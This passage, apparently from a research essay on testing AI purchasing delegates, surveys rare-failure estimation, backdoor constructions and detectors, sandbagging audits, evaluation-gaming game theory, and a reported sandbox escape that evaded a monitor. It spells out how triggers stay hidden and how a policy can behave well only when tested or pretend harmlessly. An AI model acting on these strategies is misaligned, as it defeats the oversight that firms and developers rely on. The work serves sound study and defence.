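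Running enough tests is then less of an obstacle than inventing realistic orders and judging the answers. Three million orders are 300 years of the firm's purchases, so the firm would have to invent nearly all of them, and its conclusions would depend on how realistic they were. It would also have to judge 3 million answers, and Butler and Finelli remarked that deciding whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short follow-up to their earlier paper, similarly observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether testers could trust the simulation and their means of telling right answers from wrong. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence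 available about it.

A second model from a different developer may be worth having to check each order, but a firm can't get the pair's joint error rate by multiplying their separate rates. If each model erred on 1 order in 5,000, both would err together on 1 in 25 million only if their errors were independent. Aircraft engineers had hoped for such independence in programs written by separate teams. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another on the same input more likely.

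### Estimating rare failures from near misses

The bound uses only whether each test failed. A language model provides more information, because it assigns a probability to everything it might do. The delegate may have chosen well on two orders, but with a 1% chance of a bad choice on one and a one-in-a-million chance on the other. Several recent methods use these probabilities to estimate the probability of failures that no test has yet produced.

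*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a specified bad output. The method measures this probability for a few hundred requests and extrapolates from how the ten highest values rise. It assumes, based on the statistics of extreme events, that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

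Suppose the firm measures the probability that the delegate wrongly picks supplier A on each of 1,000 orders. The highest probability is 10^−4 and the tenth highest is 10^−6. The tenth highest of 1,000 is roughly the highest the firm would expect among 100, so going from 100 orders to 1,000 reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the highest probability among 10,000 orders will be 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and the highest among 100,000 will be about 1 in 60, so the firm would be warned of the risk without having seen the delegate make a wrong choice.

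In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models of the time and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for theirs. Their average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50.

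Another of their experiments is closer to the purchasing case because nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely each assistant was to choose the worse of two options in questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no assistant in the sample had preferred the worse option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, and an assistant's answers may not match how it acts.

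Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular wording of the bad output, which a model's software can compute in a single pass. Real failures can take many wordings, and measuring their total probability by sampling takes many answers when that probability is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, need fewer answers because they sample from a corrupted version of the model. They add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the corrupted one. If half of 500 answers from the corrupted version are harmful, and their average weight is 1/5,000, the estimated rate for the original is 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need tens of thousands of answers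 to measure a rate that low.

On 313 harmful requests, the estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 plain random samples per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Testing each request only once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, taking its most probable words, but to 74% at least once in the 10,000 random samples.

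Rewording a request mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. A firm that replays one recorded order many times could therefore measure that order's risk precisely and still misjudge nearly identical orders. Estimates over many requests were a better guide. After measuring 30% of 7,725 paraphrases, Angell and colleagues could reliably predict how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of risk.

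Their method requires the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm, and they tested it on fairly small models answering single questions. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model in stages, without a corrupted version, and shift effort to the unfinished answers whose internal activity suggests that they are heading for the failure. Some methods return an estimate of exactly zero for something possible, which is the error Dijkstra warned against. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite in that case and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

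These methods soften Dijkstra's conclusion for one kind of fault. If the firm can name the bad behaviour, and its probability rises gradually from order to order, near misses give an estimate well below the 3/n limit. The probability may not rise gradually under the delegate's rule. Suppose the rule makes the bad choice 90% likely on 1 order in 5,000 and has no effect on the others. A sample of 1,000 orders that misses the affected ones then contains no near misses caused by the rule, and a forecast from it will be too low. The firm must also know to measure the probability of choosing supplier A. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three powers of ten and did not study changes in the kind of request between testing and use. Their forecasts, like the simple bound, therefore assume that the orders in use are similar to those tested.

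### Checking every case, and proof

Testing can prove a function correct if the number of possible inputs is finite and every one is tried, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out. If situations differ only in thirty yes-or-no features, the firm could in principle test all 1.07 billion of them. At 7.5 cents each, this would cost about $80 million, and ten more features would multiply the cost by 1,024.

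A firm can afford to test every situation if it limits the information the delegate receives. Suppose the delegate receives only the ranking of five suppliers' prices and whether each can deliver on time. There are 120 rankings and 32 combinations of delivery answers, which makes 3,840 situations. If the firm runs the model itself in a mode that always gives the same output for the same input, running each situation once costs about $290 and shows exactly what the delegate will do, including any preference for one supplier. If the model samples its answers instead, 100 runs of a situation without a fault don't rule out a 3% fault rate there, so the firm would need to read the model's probabilities directly.

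With the narrower input, the delegate could no longer read a supplier's message about moving its warehouse, and judging that kind of information was most of the reason for using a model. Once the firm has a complete table of 3,840 answers, it could also correct the table and place its orders directly from it.

Proof, Dijkstra's alternative to testing, suits the software around the delegate better than the delegate itself. A proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen, such as "places an order above $10,000", and "favours a supplier without good reason" is not exact. Suppose the delegate can only propose orders, and a short program sends a proposal on if the total is at most $10,000 and rejects it otherwise. Checking those two cases proves that no order above $10,000 goes out, whatever the delegate's policy, so the firm doesn't need to know which policy it has.

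Littlewood and Strigini caution that proofs can contain mistakes and that they apply to a formal description, which may not match the world. For example, the delegate could split a $30,000 purchase into three orders without breaking the rule. Their later paper also distinguishes evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults. Careful proof and review can give good grounds for believing that a checking program of a few lines has no faults, without millions of tests. The firm can't do the same for a policy that covers a billion situations, so it has to rely on sampling for whatever the checks leave to the delegate's judgement.

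## Faults that appear only on a trigger

Clean tests put a bound on how often a fault affects orders like the ones the firm tested. That bound gives much less protection if somebody knows the trigger and can use it at will.

Suppose a dishonest employee of the developer trained the delegate to choose supplier A whenever a quote contains a certain odd phrase. Researchers call such a planted fault a backdoor and the phrase its trigger. The firm tests the delegate on 15,000 past orders and finds nothing, because none of the old quotes contained the phrase. It correctly concludes, with 95% confidence, that the fault affects at most about 1 in 5,000 orders like those. Supplier A then buys the phrase from the employee and puts it in every quote. If each order now costs the firm $150 too much, the firm loses $1.5 million a year.

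Unlimited access to the model doesn't solve the problem, because the tester still has to choose what to type. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example in which the trigger is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. There are about 5.8 billion billion possible four-token sequences, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 185,000 years to try them all.

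An accidental trigger, such as the one behind the delegate's rule favouring one supplier, is less dangerous in this respect. Nobody knows what it is, so it occurs only by chance.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

For some models, testers can't do much better than guess whether there is a hidden trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of past applications. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. It could then sell this service to applicants.

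A backdoor in their sense consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives whatever answer the key's owner wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Black-box undetectability applies to a tester who can only query the model, and white-box undetectability to one who also has its complete description, including every weight.

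Their black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, with which anyone can check a signature but nobody can forge one. The construction works as follows:

1. The trainer takes any finished classifier and generates a pair of keys.
2. The trainer treats each input as a message m and a leftover part z that barely affects its meaning. In a supplier's quote, z might be a long reference number.
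3. The trainer adds a procedure that uses the public key to check whether z is a valid signature of m.
4. If z is not valid, as with practically every ordinary input, the classifier's own answer stands. If it is valid, the added procedure replaces the answer.
5. To set off the backdoor, the trainer signs m with the secret key and puts the signature in place of z.

A tester who found an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would have forged a signature. Clean tests therefore provide no evidence about whether the backdoor exists, however many the tester runs and however cleverly the tester chooses them. Someone who reads the altered model's code still can't find a triggering input, but may notice a signature check, which an honest classifier doesn't need, so this backdoor is only black-box undetectable. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help a tester make new ones,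 because a signature for one message is not valid for another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives a white-box result for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights start as random numbers. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. If they are right, the bank could inspect every weight and all the training data without detecting the backdoor. The backdoor's weakness is that its trigger is the same small addition to every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can copy it.

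*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks of any depth, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can follow how. An honest company might do this to protect its trade secrets. In the paper's construction, a dishonest company trains the network, converts it into a logical circuit, adds a signature check, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. No efficient algorithm can tell this network from one that an honest company obfuscated without the check.

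One construction for language models combines an honest and a malicious model in one. A secret code hidden in the wording of a prompt, for example in a pattern of deliberate typing errors, switches it from the honest model to the malicious one. It depends on the assumption that a suitable way of hiding the code exists, and leaves open how to make the trigger non-replicable.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, drop the restriction to efficient testers. In deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix, the backdoored and honest versions are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. This backdoor does less than the earlier ones, because the trainer can turn any input into a very different one that produces nearly the same output but cannot choose the output.

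| Construction | Models covered | What the tester may have | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check added to the model | Any classifier | Any feasible number of queries | Functions exist that are easy to compute and hard to reverse |
| Tampered random numbers | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | All the weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random data, are hard |
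| Signature check or secret code hidden by obfuscation | Networks and language models that the developer obfuscates | All the weights | As for signatures, and a strong form of obfuscation exists; for language models, also a way to hide a code in text |
| Tampered first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the others | All the weights and unlimited computing power | Nothing for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from matching its effect |

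A firm may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which cancels any change much smaller than the noise. Similarly, a separate program could reword each quote before a purchasing delegate reads it, which would break a signature hidden in the text. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change. Rewording also would not remove a trigger that depends on meaning, such as an order for a particular kind of part.

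### What the theorems do not show

Each of these theorems assumes a trainer who deliberately builds the fault into the weights, the random numbers or the released program, so none of them shows that ordinary training produces such faults. The language-model result also requires obfuscation that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical, so it doesn't cover the ordinary language model a purchasing firm would use.

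There is also a limit on what an attacker can do through training data alone. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who adds training examples whose labels depend on whether they contain the trigger. If training on a certain number of these examples makes the model follow the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers, then the rule can be learned from that many examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers just as well. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

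Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the rule as hard as a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The purchasing firm gains little from this directly, because it has no labelled examples. Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender has them and shows that reconstruction is then no harder than planting the backdoor. It doesn't help a defender find a first triggered failure.

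Faults with triggers can also arise without an attacker. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a multi-year US intelligence research programme, describes "natural Trojans", which models acquire by learning false shortcuts. A model whose training images always show cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted backdoor.

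In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models while testing ways to repair them. As mentioned earlier, a model trained to write insecure code also gave alarming advice on unrelated subjects. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad training examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to cooking, but when the question "I feel bored on a road trip" became "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

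Insecure code produced a stronger effect. GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the questions asked for answers in a format resembling code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Training on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good examples also left models that looked sound on the standard questions but misbehaved when a question contained cues related to code.

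In each case, the trigger was an unintended one: a resemblance to the bad training examples. Suppose the purchasing delegate's training data included some corrupt negotiations over ship parts, and the developer tried to fix this by adding many honest negotiations over other goods. The delegate could then pass every general test and still cheat on an order for a propeller. These experiments used large proportions of deliberately bad data, so they don't show how common such faults are in commercial models.

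### Sleeper agents and the tools that look for them

The best-known experiment on planted triggers in language models is the 2024 "sleeper agents" study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to be helpful until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the instructions, and then to behave harmfully. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the cue can look innocent, so such models pass standard safety evaluations. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The 2024 study showed that a developer can't rely on further training to remove a triggered fault. It did not show that such faults arise by accident, since the researchers had planted this one.

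Researchers have since found several ways to detect such faults using the model's internals. One is a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary case, they ranked the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Some worked without any examples of the trigger. A firm could run a probe on every live order without having to guess the trigger beforehand. But these probes were tested on models built for the experiments, and someone who knew about the probe might train a backdoor to evade it.

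Microsoft's scanner is designed to recover the trigger using three regularities in backdoored models. When a tester prompts these models with the special markers of their chat format, they tend to repeat fragments of the data that planted the backdoor. Their attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input matter, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Finally, part of the trigger often works as well as the whole.

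This imprecision makes guessing much cheaper. In some models a single token of the trigger is enough to set off the fault. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a firm could then try each token in its own test order for about $3,700, at the earlier price of 7.5 cents per order. An attacker can make this harder by training the model not to respond to incomplete triggers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the scanner may miss such backdoors.

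Microsoft tested its scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. When the response varied, as with insecure code, it found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Khilar reports that a method that looks for the attention pattern detected, at best, 36 of 41 sleeper agents, with no false alarms.

Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model it was trained from, without running the suspect, and measures how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Any further training affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar also measures a few harmless models trained from the same original and looks for a token that is affected unusually strongly in the suspect by comparison. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top token was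 part of the trigger.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method by training the model to keep the detection measure low. The method succeeded in neither of two cases at any penalty strength tried, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Restoring all the weights that the method reads to their original values also left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it.

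*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features that people can often interpret. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, some features almost perfectly distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts, but switching off those features did not necessarily stop the triggered behaviour.

Other methods may help an investigator narrow the search for a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one such method on a reconstruction of a sleeper agent with 7 billion parameters. The method ranked phrases similar to the trigger first, although none of them set off the behaviour.

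It is less clear how well these methods work on the largest models. Khilar cites one that uses only a model's weights. It separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. The TrojAI report similarly found that analysing weights works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. Searching for an input that triggers the fault worked better as models grew, but needed much more computing. The report considers the problem unsolved for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

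### Auditing exercises with planted behaviours

In an auditing exercise, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose objective was to exploit flaws in the way its trainers scored it, and which had learned to conceal this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective.

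In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere made the task harder by including innocent models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability. A red team of three or four people trained five models from Llama 3.3 70B. Two performed below their ability unless the input contained a password, so here the trigger brought out the good performance. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, that were meant to attract suspicion.

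A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers among the five models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes on the models' internals. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but also accused all three innocent models, partly because their habits also set off the probes. The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved innocent models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than coin tosses would on average.

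The result comes from one team and five models. The red team was trying to deceive, so a fault that arises by accident may be easier to find. An earlier trial with simpler models went better, though the team still missed one sandbagger. The exercise matters for a purchasing firm because the firm would also suspect harmless quirks. For example, a delegate that always asks supplier A first may have no bias towards it.

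Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, also from Llama 3.3 70B, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, a preference for one country's interests, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to employees of one AI company. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. They ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

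| The investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and transcripts of prepared scenarios | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and internal activity that the investigator altered to make answers more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, and many varied openings of the model's answer written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |

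The habit of praising employees of one company resembles a triggered fault, because the model behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found it in ordinary conversation. When a helper model made the target write the user's side of the conversation, the target invented users who worked for that company. The investigator followed up this clue to the trigger and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

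Tools that examine the model's internals helped less than these, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Often the investigator had the evidence but failed to use it. In models that hard-coded answers to programming tests, for example, the internal features pointed to programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

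The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is already outdated, so the results probably understate what a current model could do with the same tools. But the exercise was easier than a real audit in other ways, because the investigator knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses. A purchasing firm doesn't know whether its delegate has a fault, and would have to check ten suspicions, most or all of them false.

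### What queries, weights and training data each add

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who can only query a model will miss important faults. Such an auditor has to choose queries by rules of thumb, which tend to miss backdoors. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without correcting the fault.

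An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, and follow them step by step instead of guessing. The auditor can also disturb the model's internal activity directly, which may bring out a fault even if the auditor never finds the text that triggers it. Retraining the model on a few examples was the most effective test in Taylor and colleagues' exercise.

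*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) regards black-box access as the necessary minimum. It stresses that the results describe how the system will actually behave, whatever goes on inside it, and that the developer takes fewer risks than by handing over the model. Sheshadri and colleagues' results partly support this, since their best tools used only inputs and outputs. But these tools also had to be able to start the model's answer for it or make it continue raw text, which an ordinary chat interface may not allow. A firm that wants to look for triggers should ask its provider for these options, which reveal much less than the weights do.

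Training data can reveal the trigger to an auditor. A developer who found poisoned fish recipes in the training data would know to test questions about fishing. The data may also contain the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs, because an attacker who poisons the data leaves them there. Microsoft's scanner recovers some of the same information from the weights when the model repeats fragments of its poisoned data. Training data would not help against a trainer who tampered with the random numbers or the weights directly.

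No organisation can read all of a large model's training data, but a developer could search it for the names of the firm's five suppliers. That search would be a useful check on the delegate's rule if the rule depends on a name in the data.

If a triggered fault affects a real order, the firm's log will contain the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoored agents that change their tool calls but not their replies to the user. A log of the replies alone would show nothing unusual, but a log that included the tool calls would contain evidence of the fault.

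Someone still has to notice that the order was bad. If the trigger is a single word, finding it is then fairly cheap. Suppose the quote has 2,000 words. The firm can delete the first half and replay the order 20 times. If the delegate still chooses the wrong supplier, the trigger is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The firm repeats this with the half that contains the trigger and finds the word after 11 rounds, or 220 replays, for less than $20. If the trigger is a combination of features, the firm would need more replays and might have to vary the features one at a time.

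If the firm finds a trigger word in the log, it can block that word. A backdoor built on digital signatures would need a different trigger for every order, though, so blocking the logged trigger would not stop the next one.

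## Policies that behave differently when tested

A delegate can change its behaviour in response to signs that it is being tested. Suppose the purchasing delegate takes the best offer whenever an order looks like a test and favours supplier A on all the others. Both this delegate and a sound one will pass any number of tests, so the firm can't tell from the results which it has.

Economists call this pooling. A bad type can pool with a good one whenever it loses nothing by passing. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how types can separate instead. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, but employers can't see which is which. Education makes neither more productive, but it takes the unproductive worker twice as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certificate and 1 to everyone else. If the effort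 of getting a certificate is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for the productive worker and 1.5 for the unproductive one, only the productive worker will get one, and employers can rely on it. If it were equivalent to losing 0.75 for both, both would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

A test order is like the second certificate. No money reaches supplier A during a test, so a policy that favours A loses nothing by buying well in one. A test can separate the types only if the bad type has to give up something to pass that the good type doesn't. For example, a bad type that can't tell real orders from tests has to buy well on real orders too if it is to pass, so it gives up the chance to favour A.

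A policy that behaves differently when tested can exist without a motive, like other hidden types. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and switched the car to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) also describes an experiment in which such a policy evolved without anyone writing it. Researchers who wanted to keep replication rates low in evolving digital organisms checked the rates during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast at all other times.

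### The evaluation game

Kovařík and colleagues analyze a game in which a company tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it detects no deliberate security flaw, uses it 10,000 times. The company initially believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is a bad type, which prefers to do harm once in use. A good type never does harm. In the purchasing firm's case, the 10,000 uses correspond to a year's orders, and a harm is an order that wrongly goes to supplier A.

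The value of the tests depends mainly on what the bad type can tell about its circumstances. The table's last row and column are calculated from their model.

| The bad type | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Harms in 10,000 uses if it passes | Chance that an assistant with a clean record is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm 1% of the time, always | 1 in 23,000 | 100 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | Up to 10,000 | 50% |
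| Can't tell tests from use | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Sees proof of real use 1 time in 100 | 100% | 100 | 50% |

In the first row, the bad type has a fixed fault rate, as in the bound from clean tests. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, so the odds that an assistant with a clean record is bad are below 1 in 20,000.

In the second row, the assistant behaves well in tests and causes harm in use. This could happen if the company relied on a standard benchmark, since a model trained on much of the internet may have read about it. The tests then show only a minimum level of ability, because the assistant can do at least what it did in them.

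Even a small chance that a policy recognises tests limits what a firm can learn from testing. Suppose one bad type in ten recognises tests and the other nine do harm 1% of the time. A long clean record then lowers the chance of a bad type from 50% to about 9%, and further tests won't lower it below that.

In the third row, the tests look exactly like real use, and the assistant doesn't remember having taken them. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. A bad type that does harm with probability p passes the tests with probability (1 − p)^1000 and then does 10,000p harms. If p is high the company catches it, and if p is low it does little harm. Its expected number of harms is therefore

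(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

which is largest when p is 1/1001. At that rate it has a 37% chance of escaping, and then does about 10 harms.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of why an agent that can't recall its past does best by acting at random. The agent passes three points and can stop or continue at each. Stopping at the third earns 10, continuing past all three earns 1, and stopping earlier earns nothing. The points look alike, so the agent has to follow the same rule at each. Always stopping earns 0, always continuing earns 1, and continuing with probability 20/27 each time earns 1.83 on average.

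The calculation finds the policy that would do the most harm against this test, so it doesn't matter that training, rather than the AI delegate itself, sets p. That policy causes an average of 3.7 harms, after allowing for the 63% chance that the company catches it. If tests are random draws from the same orders as real use, no policy can cause more on average. At $150 a harm, the purchasing firm's expected loss is then at most about $550 a year.

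In this worst case, running more tests makes the bad type misbehave less often but doesn't make the company more likely to catch it. With 10,000 tests, the most harmful rate of misbehavior falls to about 1 in 10,000, the chance of escaping detection is still 37%, and an assistant that escapes does about one harm.

The result also depends on what the bad type gets from honest work, which Kovařík and colleagues set to zero in this example. By their formula, if one honest use is worth even a thousandth as much to the bad type as one harm, it never does harm, because it has too much to lose by failing a test. If it dislikes an honest use as much as it likes a harm, it does harm half the time and the company almost certainly catches it.

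### Clues that appear only in real use

A purchasing delegate might see a courier's tracking page for a real shipment, which the firm's invented orders would lack. Kovařík and colleagues study such clues with a model from *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024). In each case, the AI either sees conclusive proof that it is in a test or in real use, or sees nothing informative. A bad type behaves well when it sees proof of a test and does harm when it sees proof of real use. Its behaviour is harder to determine when it sees nothing informative.

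Suppose no test contains proof that it is a test, and 1 real order in 100 contains proof that it is real. If the bad type did harm in unclear cases, it would risk failing a test each time and losing all the orders where it could do harm safely. It does better to do harm only when it sees proof that an order is real. It then passes every test, however many the company runs, and does harm about 100 times.

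Extra tests can make detection less likely. If the proof appears in only 1 real order in 2,000, a bad type facing 1,000 tests will also do harm in about 1 unclear case in 2,000. It fails the tests 39% of the time, and does about 10 harms if it passes. With 2,000 tests it does no harm in unclear cases, so the total falls to about 5 harms, but it always passes and the company has no chance of finding out that it has a bad type.

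When the clues appear in tests instead, the absence of a clue suggests real use. If 900 of the 1,000 tests are recognisable as tests, the bad type can do harm in 1% of cases without a clue. It again escapes detection 37% of the time, but then does harm 100 times. The 1,000 tests are worth about as much as 100 tests it can't recognise.

Kovařík and colleagues suggest narrowing what the AI sees in use until it matches what the AI sees in tests. The firm could remove tracking pages and current dates before the delegate reads an order. If the delegate keeps a memory of past orders, the firm would have to give the tested copy an equally convincing memory.

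Replaying a real order has an important advantage over inventing a test. The delegate receives exactly what it saw the first time, so it can't tell the replay from the original and behave differently because it is being tested. This holds only for the recorded decision. If the firm swaps two suppliers' names, the altered order may contain an inconsistency that looks artificial, and if the run continues past the recorded decision, simulated suppliers may reveal that it is a test. A counterfactual query about a supplier that doesn't exist also lacks this protection.

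### Harm that nobody recognises

The analysis so far has assumed that the company recognises every harm in a test. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option for the bad type, called pretending, which is the most harmful thing the AI can do without any risk of detection. Pretending looks the same as good behaviour to the evaluator. A bad type with this option never behaves well, but either pretends or does open harm.

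Suppose supplier A can overcharge by $10 on any order, and nobody will question it if the delegate records a plausible reason, such as delivery a day sooner. An open harm costs $150. By the same formula as before, a bad type gives up open harm altogether once a disguised overcharge is worth more than about a thousandth of an open harm. Here it is worth a fifteenth, so the bad type passes every test and costs the firm $100,000 a year. By comparison, the open harms of the bad type that escapes in the third row would cost $1,500. More realistic tests won't help with this. The firm needs a better judge of purchases, or replays with the suppliers' names swapped.

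Recent models have become better at causing harm that a monitor misses. The UK AI Security Institute had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate for earlier models was less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

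### Screening, disciplining and commitment

Chen and colleagues study a principal who can neither punish an AI nor restrict what it does, and can only simulate the task and hide from the AI whether the task is real. Testing can screen, which means exposing the bad type before use, and it can discipline, which means making a bad type that gets through behave better in use. They find that a principal who commits to a testing rule in advance can do either as well as it likes by running enough tests.

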